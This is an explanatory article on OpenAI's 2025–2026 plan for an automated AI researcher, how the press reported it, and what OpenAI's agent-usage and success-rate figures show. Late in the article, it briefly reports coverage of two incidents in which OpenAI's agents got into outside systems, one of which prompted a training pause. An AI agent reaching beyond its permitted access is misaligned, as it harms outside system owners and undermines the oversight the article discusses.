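# How the press and experts received OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

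## What OpenAI announced, and when

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is trying to build what it calls an automated AI researcher, a system of many AI programs that would work together on large research projects with little human guidance. Its target date is March 2028. As an interim goal, it planned to build an "AI research intern" by September 2026 that could take over research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. That month, OpenAI announced that it had built one.

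OpenAI's planned "AI researcher" is an AI system that does research on AI. Its first job is to help OpenAI's own staff build better AI, though the company hopes it will eventually work on mathematics or biology. People in the field call it recursive self-improvement (RSI) when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. A writer at The Information, a technology news site, described AI that can do research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

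### Reasoning models, agents and Codex

The plan builds on two fairly recent developments in language models, the systems behind chatbots.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem step by step, in writing, before it answers. Researchers call the written steps the model's chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's confidence in the method to mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results. A reasoning model can use far more computing on a hard question than on an easy one. Test-time compute is the usual name for the computing a model uses while it answers, as opposed to during training. It matters for the plan because OpenAI can get better results by letting an existing model think for longer, as well as by training a bigger one.

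An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Given a goal, the model chooses an action, such as running a program. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. This repeats until the task is done or a person steps in.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A researcher can have it change the code for an experiment, start the run and look for the cause if it crashes. Some people already worked this way in October 2025. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) preserves a post in which a developer called xjdr wrote that Codex now ran most of their experiments, with a screenshot of it managing 16 at once. Pachocki regards Codex as a very early version of the automated researcher. He said on a 2026 podcast that he expected "a steady evolution" from Codex towards more autonomy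 and longer running times (transcribed by thetranscriptdesk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*).

### The livestream of October 2025

Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first gave the dates on 28 October 2025, in a livestream titled *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Harvey (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that OpenAI completed a corporate restructuring the same day. A nonprofit foundation would now control a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated mission), which could raise the enormous sums the research would need. Altman began the livestream by promising unusual openness about OpenAI's internal research goals.

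Pachocki supported the dates with what he called the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can do. He estimated it at about five hours for the models of autumn 2025, and cited contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition in which models had matched the best human contestants. He expected the horizon to keep growing rapidly through better algorithms and more computing, particularly test-time compute, which he thought could still increase by several orders of magnitude. He thought it reasonable to use entire data centres on a problem that really mattered, such as a scientific breakthrough.

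On this measure the intern was a fairly modest step. If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, its tasks would be about five times as long as those Pachocki said models could already do, and OpenAI had given itself between ten and eleven months to get there. The five-hour figure probably overstates what the models could do in a laboratory, because a contest problem comes with a precise statement and a way to score the answer, and much laboratory work does not. Pachocki gave no number of hours for the 2028 system, which he described as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

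Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Altman then said "we may be totally wrong", and added that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". He said only that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called this the main focus of OpenAI's research programme.

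The next day Altman posted the plan on X. In the post, which Kellogg reproduces, he called the two dates "internal goals" and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, but he thought the possible effects were large enough that the public should know about it. He also expected OpenAI's systems to make small new discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones by 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

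Altman was openly unsure about the timetable but fairly confident that the research would work. OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. Later in the livestream, he said that it would need much more if Pachocki's research came to fruition, "which we think it will".

Altman and Pachocki presented the dates as targets by which OpenAI organises its own research, and neither tied them to a product the public could buy. Altman also used the 2028 goal to avoid a debate over the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When a viewer asked when AGI would arrive, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that he would rather build an automated researcher by March 2028,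 and define what that means, than find a definition of AGI to satisfy everyone.

### The interview of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 MIT Technology Review published an interview with Pachocki by its writer Will Douglas Heaven, which is the source of the phrase "North Star". Heaven interviewed only Pachocki, so this was not a joint statement by the company's leaders. OpenAI had announced the dates almost five months earlier, though anyone who first heard of the plan from the interview could easily have thought it was new. The Decoder's news report on the interview, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, noted that OpenAI had announced the intern "last fall".

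The interview gave a fuller picture of the system and its place in the company. As a North Star, the automated researcher gives a common direction to OpenAI's existing work on reasoning models and agents. In October Pachocki had also described the company's safety research, including its work on reading models' chains of thought, as preparation for very capable systems of this kind. The 2028 version would consist of many agents, and Pachocki wanted it to tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even in economics and politics. He expected OpenAI to eventually have the equivalent of "a whole research lab in a data center". He could imagine such centres one day doing the work of entire corporations, which led him to discuss concentrated power and the role of governments.

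He also put limits on the claim, some of them drawn from his own work. A year earlier he had written all his code by hand in Vim, a plain text editor, without autocomplete. The latest models changed his mind, because experiments that used to take him a week to code now took AI a weekend. But he would not let a model "take the reins and design the whole thing", and he said that how useful the tools were depended on the person and the task. He said people would still be in charge and set the goals, and he did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028. Heaven's article also reported the doubts of an outside researcher, Doug Downey, about long chains of work.

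One can accept all of Pachocki's caveats and still think that he was forecasting something drastic. People could set the goals and still hand over nearly everything that comes after, which is most of a laboratory's work. His remark about design was a judgement on the models of March 2026, but he was describing a system two years away. As for the caveat about being as smart as people in all ways, he wrote six months later in *An Alien Mind* that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it "just needs to surpass enough of them".

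Altman also spoke in public that month, but the only appearance with a long transcript came before the interview. Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* begins partway through his onstage conversation in Washington on 11 March and does not mention the intern, the automated researcher or the 2028 date. Some of his remarks still fit the plan. He talked about a point at which a prize-winning scientist could no longer do the job without heavy use of AI. He also said models might someday use billions of dollars' worth of computing on a single valuable problem, which is close to what Pachocki had said in October about using entire data centres. According to Altman, the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and its latest at the time, GPT-5.4. If that is even roughly right, it helps explain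 why the company thought running agents for days would become affordable.

### The restatements of June and September 2026

Altman endorsed the plan again on 8 June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which listed OpenAI's three main goals as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy, and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki kept the March 2028 date but softened the wording, saying they believed that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems, working "in tandem" with its own researchers. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

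This version differs from the October goal in what would count as success, though it may be the same goal in friendlier language. A laboratory could hand a large fraction of its work to AI in pieces, with people connecting the pieces, and still have no system able to deliver a large project by itself. Pachocki had promised in October 2025 to aim for such a system.

By September the three goals had become "north stars", with the automated researcher first. In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki described it as the way to get through the next period of AI progress. He proposed building the system, working with it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and to act by human values), and finding ways for people to stay part of the process. He called this by far the most urgent of the three north stars.

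The emphasis had shifted since March, when the list of subjects ranged from mathematics to politics. Pachocki now wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but chose not to because RSI and automated alignment research were more pressing. He also sounded uneasy about the project. He expected the current path to lead to automated AI research and thought OpenAI had to pursue it to remain at the frontier, but he stressed that this did not make greatly accelerating the field the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term.

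On the same day, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal by its own measurements, and repeated the March 2028 date for an automated researcher that would work "under human supervision". Altman told the company's developer conference on 29 September, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). He had talked in October 2025 about defining what an automated researcher is, but neither *Built for broad benefit* nor *Research acceleration* sets a test that outsiders could use in March 2028 to check whether OpenAI has built one.

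## How the news was reported, from MIT Technology Review to bug.hr

Most of the stories about OpenAI's plan that spread in late March 2026 were based on Heaven's interview with Pachocki. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) came out in MIT Technology Review on Friday 20 March, and by Sunday at least one news app carried a three-sentence version. The people who rewrote the story generally had no sources of their own, so their versions differ mainly in what they kept.

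The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, and Hvylya, a Ukrainian site with an English edition, both published reports based on Heaven's article. On Inshorts, an Indian app for very short news summaries, *OpenAI building fully automated AI researcher that needs no human help* (Agarwal, 2026) condensed the story to 59 words and referred readers to NewsBytes, an Indian news site, for more.

| Version | Where the material came from | Outside expert | Pachocki's limits | Objections |
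| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heaven, MIT Technology Review | His own interview with Pachocki | Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI | Kept | Errors over long chains of work; concentrated power |
| The Decoder | Heaven's article | None in the free part | Kept, and in the headline | Concentrated power, in Pachocki's words |
| Hvylya | Heaven's article, plus a comparison with Anthropic | Downey, as Heaven quoted him | Left out | Errors over long chains of work |
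| Agarwal, Inshorts | NewsBytes | None | Left out, except that the intern would take on only a few specific problems | None |

### Same interview, different worries

Heaven's article raised worries about both power and reliability. The Decoder's coverage made power seem the main worry about the plan, while Hvylya emphasized reliability.

The Decoder's headline focused on Pachocki's view that the models were not yet good enough to design complex systems. The article also kept his remark that people should stay in charge, and his warning that data centres able to do a whole company's work would create "extremely concentrated power that's in some ways unprecedented". The summary is careful and probably the fairest of the three to Pachocki. But the free part quotes nobody else, so anyone who read only that part saw no doubts except his. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and runs the project,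 and he could be candid about the limits of current models but still be a poor judge of whether his own plan will work.

Hvylya quoted an outsider, Downey, who warned that mistakes become more likely as tasks are chained together and also praised Codex. It kept his admission that he had not yet tried the newest GPT-5 models, so his findings "might already be stale". Writers usually cut that kind of qualification first when they shorten a story. Hvylya left out everything about people staying in charge, as well as the questions of safety and power.

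Hvylya also wrote that the idea was "not new", because OpenAI's rival Anthropic had disclosed that its AI wrote up to 90% of its training code. The comparison is a bit misleading. When AI writes most of the code, people can still decide what every experiment is for and what the results mean, and OpenAI's own staff were already using Codex in roughly this way. The 2028 system is supposed to take over much of the rest of the project as well. OpenAI's own announcement five months earlier, which Hvylya did not mention, would have been a better precedent.

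Heaven's wording may have contributed to that. His opening describes the automated researcher as "a new grand challenge" and a "new research goal", and Hvylya called it "the new goal". A writer who worked only from the interview had little reason to look up the October livestream, where Altman had been much blunter about the chance of failure. Neither Hvylya's story nor Agarwal's includes his warning that OpenAI "may totally fail".

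### "Needs no human help"

Agarwal's headline is the clearest distortion in these stories, though an understandable one. Heaven had written that the system would be able to "go off and tackle large, complex problems by itself", and OpenAI calls it an automated researcher. But a system could work by itself during a project, with nobody correcting it, and still depend on people to choose the project and decide what to do with the results. Pachocki made this point in the interview: "Of course, you still want people in charge and setting the goals." Agarwal left the remark out, and a reader who sees "no human help" may well assume that nobody would be in charge.

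The headline therefore hides the question of who would be in charge, which was one of the things Pachocki said he was worried about.

The digest also gives September as the date for the intern but no date for the full system, so a reader could easily have concluded that the automated researcher was six months away.

Other rewrites were sloppier with the dates. *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Research System by September 2026* (2026), which the technology site GReverse published on 29 March, dropped the word "intern" from its headline, making the September goal sound like the final one. It then allowed "two and a half years to replace entire research departments", which would end in late September 2028, about six months after OpenAI's target. Pachocki had talked about having the equivalent of a research lab in a data centre, which is not quite the same as replacing existing departments. GReverse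 kept the questions about risk and power but changed some of the quotations. Pachocki had spoken of "a couple of people" doing the work of a large organisation, which GReverse changed to "two people". It also said "the question isn't whether it'll work", although Altman and Downey had both treated that as an open question.

gentic.news' *OpenAI Targets First 'AI Intern' by September 2028, Building Toward Autonomous Researchers* made the opposite mistake and moved the intern back by two years. Its source was a post on X by a user called kimmonismus. According to the story, the post gave "September" for the intern and "2028" for the full system, and whoever wrote the headline seems to have run the two together. The text underneath has the dates the right way round.

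More careful outlets also made the dates sound firmer than OpenAI had. Altman had called them "internal goals". Hvylya treated September as a deadline, and described the timeline as one of the most specific that any major laboratory had "committed to". The Decoder wrote that the intern was "set to ship in September", as if it were a product, which neither Altman nor Pachocki had promised. A reader who expected a product would judge OpenAI by whether outsiders could buy and try it in September 2026. But OpenAI could meet an internal goal by its own measurements, and later said it had done so.

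The Croatian site bug.hr publishes technology news and product reviews, has a science section and sells a print magazine, also called Bug. Its writers can be scathing about the industry. Its AI page, *Umjetna inteligencija* ("Artificial Intelligence"), lists an opinion column by Drago Galić whose title translates as "AI companies are the cancer of our time". Nothing in that title connects the column to OpenAI's plan, and searches in Croatian and English turn up no bug.hr article from March 2026 about the Pachocki interview.

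### The coverage of October 2025

Reporters were in a better position in October 2025 because the livestream was public and they could all work from the same source. The two executives had also voiced many doubts of their own.

The most pointed response came from Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, who published an article the day after the livestream headlined "How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?" Other news that day included OpenAI's restructuring and its revised agreement with Microsoft, and the livestream had also covered erotica on ChatGPT, the retirement of older models and job losses. Palazzolo singled out what she called Pachocki's "very specific prediction" about the intern and the researcher. She wrote that the hope of automating research was one reason OpenAI had worked so hard on its models' coding, since a model that codes well might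 take over jobs such as running experiments.

This was a more useful approach than most of the March rewrites took, because it treated the date as a forecast that could be right or wrong. Only subscribers can read the rest of the article, so many people will have seen Palazzolo's question but not her answer.

Other headlines differed in how certain they made the goal sound. On 29 October, India Today wrote that AI "could become a full-fledged researcher by 2028", while NewsBytes wrote that OpenAI "shall have" a legitimate AI researcher by then. Altman had said only that this was plausible, so India Today was closer, and NewsBytes made a hedged goal sound more like a promise. Five months later, NewsBytes became the source for the Inshorts digest.

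The term "AI researcher" also caused confusion, since it normally means a person. Harvey's article for the technology site eWeek had a headline about OpenAI's plan to "Fully Automate AI Researchers", which sounds like a plan to replace OpenAI's staff. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East tried to prevent this confusion by quoting Pachocki in its subheading as saying that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

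The Decoder also covered the livestream. It put the timetable under the same subheading as OpenAI's new safety plans and described the intern as a way to speed up human scientific research. That emphasis is quite far from a machine that needs no human help, though both descriptions are of the same programme.

### A hazard label and a panel of experts, both written by AI

Two reactions to the plan look at first like the judgement of an institution or of a group of specialists, and are neither.

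The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included the plan in its public monitor of AI incidents, which collects and sorts news stories about AI. The monitor labels a story an "incident" if it involves harm that has already happened, a "hazard" if it involves something that could plausibly lead to harm, and "complementary information" if it helps people understand AI without describing either. *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025), the OECD's entry, has the label "AI hazard". It lists workers and the general public as the groups affected, and connects the plan to principles such as accountability and human autonomy. The summary says that no harm has occurred but that systems like this raise concerns about future risks and the need for oversight.

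The OECD monitor's page marks both the summary and the reasoning behind the label as AI-generated, and it carries a notice that the monitor's contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Readers who miss these disclosures could easily mistake the entry for an official warning.

The reasoning is also inconsistent. The entry draws on three news stories about the livestream, from India Today, NewsBytes and Harvey at eWeek, all covering the same plan. The generated explanation for the India Today story is that future harm is plausible because of what the systems are meant to do and the scale on which OpenAI would use them. For Harvey's, it is that the potential effects are "prospective and speculative". His story got the milder label, "complementary information", even though its explanation mentions superintelligence. The label therefore seems to depend quite heavily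 on how a journalist wrote the story, and it would be a mistake to count it as a safety objection from the OECD.

The other is a panel debate dated 24 March 2026. The Council's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) has the same title as Heaven's article, which it cites as its source. The Council is a set of AI-generated characters that debate a technology story each week, and a disclaimer at the top of the page says so. The first speaker, "Nexus", is presented as a technology journalist and praises the ambition of the plan before turning to its "ethical challenges". Someone collecting reactions from search results who had not read the disclaimer could easily mistake the debate for a discussion among people who had studied the plan.

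### One outside expert

Downey is the only outside researcher named and quoted in the March stories compared here. Hvylya quotes him too, so its story does not add a second expert. He offered praise as well as scepticism. Hvylya quotes him as saying that many people were excited about building systems for longer scientific work, and he called what Codex could already do "incredibly impressive".

The number of stories is a very poor measure of how seriously experts took the plan, because another rewrite of the interview adds no evidence of what they thought. Most of the rewrites included no objections, but that does not mean specialists agreed with Pachocki. Agarwal consulted nobody for the 59-word digest, which would have read much the same whether most researchers thought the plan was sound or absurd.

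The sceptical headlines are also not evidence that experts had doubts. Palazzolo, a journalist, asked a good question, but the question alone does not show what researchers thought the answer was.

By September 2026 reporters had some numbers. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figures on how its staff were using agents, including how often people still had to step in. These figures were better evidence than an interview about the future, although they came from the company whose progress they were supposed to measure.

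The coverage shows fairly well what the public heard. Depending on the outlet, people heard about a cautious scientist who would not let a model design a whole system, or about a machine that would soon do research with no people involved. Few outside experts replied directly to the March interview. Most of the detailed arguments came from people discussing automated AI research in general or responding to the results OpenAI published in September.

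## What a research intern is, and whether OpenAI had one by September 2026

Whether OpenAI met its September goal depends a lot on what counts as an intern. Heaven, Pachocki and OpenAI each described one during 2026, and their descriptions differed mainly in how much human help the system could have.

| Date | Who described it | The intern's tasks | Help from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Heaven, after interviewing Pachocki | Specific research problems that would take a person a few days | It works "by itself" |
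| April 2026 | Pachocki, on a podcast that thetranscriptdesk transcribed | Shorter stretches of work than the full researcher's | It works mostly alone |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, announcing that it had met the goal | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | It works "under human direction" |

OpenAI's September wording, "under human direction", covers more than work an agent does "by itself". The two phrases can describe the same arrangement, as when a supervisor gives a student a problem on Monday and doesn't look at the work until Thursday. But OpenAI was also counting work with much closer supervision. It wrote in the same announcement that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on more complex tasks. A student who needed that much steering could still be called an intern, but would not have done the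 work alone.

So anyone who took the definition from Heaven's article would have expected more than OpenAI announced. It is less clear that OpenAI made its goal easier, because the words "by itself" are Heaven's. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman's own phrase from October 2025, "intern-level AI research assistant", and an assistant normally works under somebody's direction. The September definition is about as demanding as Altman's phrase and less demanding than Heaven's version.

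The most useful account for judging the claim is the one Pachocki gave in April on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. He said that the intern differs from the full researcher in how long it can work mostly alone. The obvious measure for both systems is therefore the length of task that agents can finish without help.

OpenAI's own wording separates the two systems less clearly. The intern works "under human direction" on already defined tasks. The automated researcher of 2028 will work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning (the method behind today's AI models) and alignment. A supervisor usually checks work that others have planned, so "supervision" suggests more independence than "direction", but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

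The September definition also gives no success rate. It requires the intern to be able to do well-defined tasks, "including" some that take days. A generous reader could say that agents qualified if they finished one in five of those longer tasks, while a strict reader would want them to finish most.

### A model or a student

In July 2026, two months before the announcement, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, whether the company was making progress towards the automated intern. He replied that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the latest model OpenAI had announced, over a human research intern for most tasks. Palazzolo was in Seoul for the International Conference on Machine Learning, where PhD students were queueing to talk to OpenAI's recruiters, and she told her readers that human internships at the company were likely to be in short supply.

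The headline on her article was that GPT-5.6 is "better at AI research than most human interns", which is a stronger claim than Brown's, since he was talking about whether he would choose the model or an intern. A researcher might well choose the model because it starts at once and finishes within the hour, even for work that a good student would do better. "Most tasks" could also be mostly short ones, since a laboratory has many more small jobs than projects lasting several days. Brown also works for OpenAI, whose goal he was assessing. His remark is still useful testimony from someone who assigns this kind of work, but we can learn little from it about tasks as long as those in OpenAI's definition.

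### What OpenAI measured

In September, OpenAI wrote that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal, and it published figures on how its research staff had used coding agents since January. It did not name a model or product as the intern or announce that a particular system had passed a test. Most of the figures concern how much people used the agents, and only the success rates bear directly on the definition of a research intern.

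OpenAI described its methods as preliminary. The figures cover most, but not all, of the staff's use of agents. In the figures, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

#### Spending

By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computing a model needs to run, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts at its API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay, so they do not show what the work cost OpenAI. They also go up when researchers switch to a more expensive model for the same work.

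That may be part of what happened over the summer. On OpenAI's chart, the median stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June, levels off, then climbs to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, guessed that the late-July jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Spending kept rising in the autumn. OpenAI published a second set of figures on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) put median spending in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. OpenAI said possible causes included more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

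Heavy use is some evidence that the agents were useful. OpenAI regards computing as one of the main limits on its research, so it probably wouldn't let its staff use this much of it on agents that rarely worked. But heavy use doesn't show how long the jobs were, since thousands of ten-minute jobs could take as much computing as a few jobs lasting days.

#### Running time

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday got the most attention. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. OpenAI added up the running time of all the agents in its research organisation in mid-August and compared it with the staff's working time. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the staff's.

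The arithmetic is simple:

$$3.1 \times 8 = 24.8 \text{ agent-hours per human workday}$$

That is more hours than there are in a day, so a single agent could not reach the average, but four agents running for 6.2 hours each could. Many of OpenAI's researchers worked with several agents at once, and an agent can also start subagents to handle parts of a job.

None of this measures results. Four agents that spend 6.2 hours failing to fix a bug add as much to the total as four that spend the same time completing an experiment. A better model might even lower the total by doing the same work in half the time.

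The average probably also overstates the typical researcher's use of agents. The 90th-percentile researcher was spending almost twelve times as much as the median one. If running time was similarly uneven, most researchers were well below 24.8 agent-hours, and a fairly small group accounted for much of the total. By October the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or 45.6 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Use had also spread by then, with more than two thirds of researchers averaging daily peaks of at least four agents.

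#### Experiments and requests for help

OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would let people run more experiments with or without help from agents.

Researchers were asking their colleagues for technical help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for such questions, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting noticed that fewer people came, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is more persuasive than a rise in running time because it shows a change in what people did. It suggests that agents had taken over a real part of the laboratory's support work,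 though answering a colleague's question about a broken run is a much shorter job than the ones in the definition.

#### The kinds of work

To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Economists use the database to study automation, but its descriptions are too vague for a single laboratory. One task it lists for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could mean almost anything they do. Epoch AI's researchers drew up more than sixty narrower tasks and grouped them into six phases of AI research:

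- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware, and the service that delivers models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, how models do in use, and work from outside the company.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

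OpenAI applied the scheme to tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still "a minimal fraction of agent output tokens".

That is about what one would expect from an intern. But counting tokens understates the role of planning, because a decision about which experiment to run may fit in a paragraph, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that agents were not choosing the research.

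Epoch AI's researchers also proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated each task, but OpenAI did not use it in September. At level 0, AI adds nothing, and at level 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, it does large chunks "under close human direction". At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and corrects it and approves the result.

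On this scale, OpenAI's September description of the intern sounds roughly like level 3, and perhaps level 4 on easier tasks. Heaven's phrase "by itself" would put the intern at level 5 on a small set of problems.

Anthropic has published a figure closer to this scale, estimating that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is nearly the same as level 4. However, Claude produced some of the ratings behind Anthropic's estimate, and Epoch AI's researchers call their own ratings "quite subjective".

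#### Success rates

To calculate the success rates, OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from 1 January to 31 July 2026. It used an AI agent to classify whether the coding agent had done what the researcher asked. It then grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once to correct or redirect the agent.

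Leaving out the uncertain cases may have made the agents look better than they were. It is much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis of an experiment is right, so the excluded tasks were probably more open-ended on average. An AI judge may also make some of the same mistakes as the agent and accept a plausible but wrong result. On the other hand, the sample ended five weeks before the announcement, so it missed most of the period in which staff may have been using GPT-6 Astra and could understate what the agents could do by September.

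A bigger gap between the figures and the claim is in the length of the tasks. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the longest tasks for which it discussed results would take four to eight hours. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, the tasks in the definition are three to six times as long.

The November figures are easier to interpret, because they count only tasks that agents finished without any intervention.

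| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had changed its method by then, so these rates are not directly comparable with the ones in September. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which jobs they gave to agents. The improvement would look larger than it was if they had learned which jobs suit agents, and smaller if they had become more ambitious and handed over harder jobs within each group.

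Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. An intern could be given either job, and whether it seems competent depends a lot on which one it gets.

By OpenAI's own definition, it probably had a research intern by September 2026, because the definition allows the system plenty of help and does not say how often it must succeed. By Heaven's version, OpenAI appears not to have had one. Even in October, agents failed or needed help on about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the intern was supposed to do longer tasks than those by itself.

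OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff about how much they valued the agents, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them for three months, according to The Rundown AI. People are not very good at answering questions like this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff in May and found that its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and METR's own earlier difficulty getting well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic asked different questions for a different purpose, but OpenAI's question about a hypothetical trade is at least as hard to answer accurately.

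### How the September announcement was reported

Most outlets attributed the milestone to OpenAI without challenging it. They disagreed much more about what the 3.1 figure meant.

Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), opened *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by crediting OpenAI's agents with over three days of "research output" for each day of human work. But the figure measures how long the agents ran, which doesn't show how much research they produced.

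Kahn made some smaller slips in the same direction. He wrote that the four-to-eight-hour tasks took agents that long, when OpenAI was estimating how long a person would need. He wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours, when only one had. He also described the 2028 system as able to set its own research questions, although Pachocki had said in March that people would still set the goals. Readers could still learn about the system's limits from his article, which reported the interventions, the small share of planning and OpenAI's statement that people remained in charge, but these details came well after the opening sentence.

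Business Report's headline, *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, took a similar line. "Outworking" is misleading because it is true only of the hours worked, not of the work itself.

Others caught the problem quickly. At eWeek, Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculated the 24.8 hours and explained that they do not amount to three extra researchers. She called the intern a "parallel execution layer" around people who still decide what needs doing, which describes OpenAI's figures well. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, also warned readers not to conclude that research had become three times faster. More activity does not necessarily mean faster progress, and OpenAI itself did not expect the overall pace of research to increase in proportion to these figures.

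Writers also disagreed about how impressive the intern was. TechRadar described its work as "menial tasks" in the headline for Cawley (2026), *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. That undersells the claim, since few people would call several days of a skilled researcher's work menial, though it may fairly describe much of what agents did in practice. By contrast, Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* for the security news site Help Net Security, presented the announcement as a step towards recursive self-improvement. She otherwise kept close to OpenAI's account, including its warnings about bottlenecks and computing.

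Engadget reported almost nothing about the measurements, so its readers had little basis for judging OpenAI's claim that it had an intern. It covered the announcement alongside two recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got into outside systems. One of those incidents had led the company to pause some of its training that summer.

Willison did not say whether OpenAI had met the goal. He was more interested in the spending chart, and he joked that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI", since the company had used the abbreviation without spelling it out.

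The bluntest assessment came from Gear Live (2026), a consumer technology site, which pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. It also noted that the definition depends heavily on its qualifiers: the tasks are well-defined, a person is steering, and the work lasts days, not months. Even if OpenAI's figures are entirely accurate, it is a problem that the company also decided what would count as success.

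Some coverage in other languages paid more attention to the measurements than to the milestone. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, found it unusual that a leading laboratory had published charts from its own logs, rather than launching a product or boasting about benchmarks. It said such companies often claim that their research is speeding up but seldom show data. The post describes the 3.1 figure as agent *labour*, which is closer to what OpenAI measured than Fortune's "output". The German newsletter Ainauten also welcomed the numbers, because the debate had previously relied on anecdotes. But it warned that they came from a company that sells agents, and that running more experiments in parallel does not prove that the results are better.

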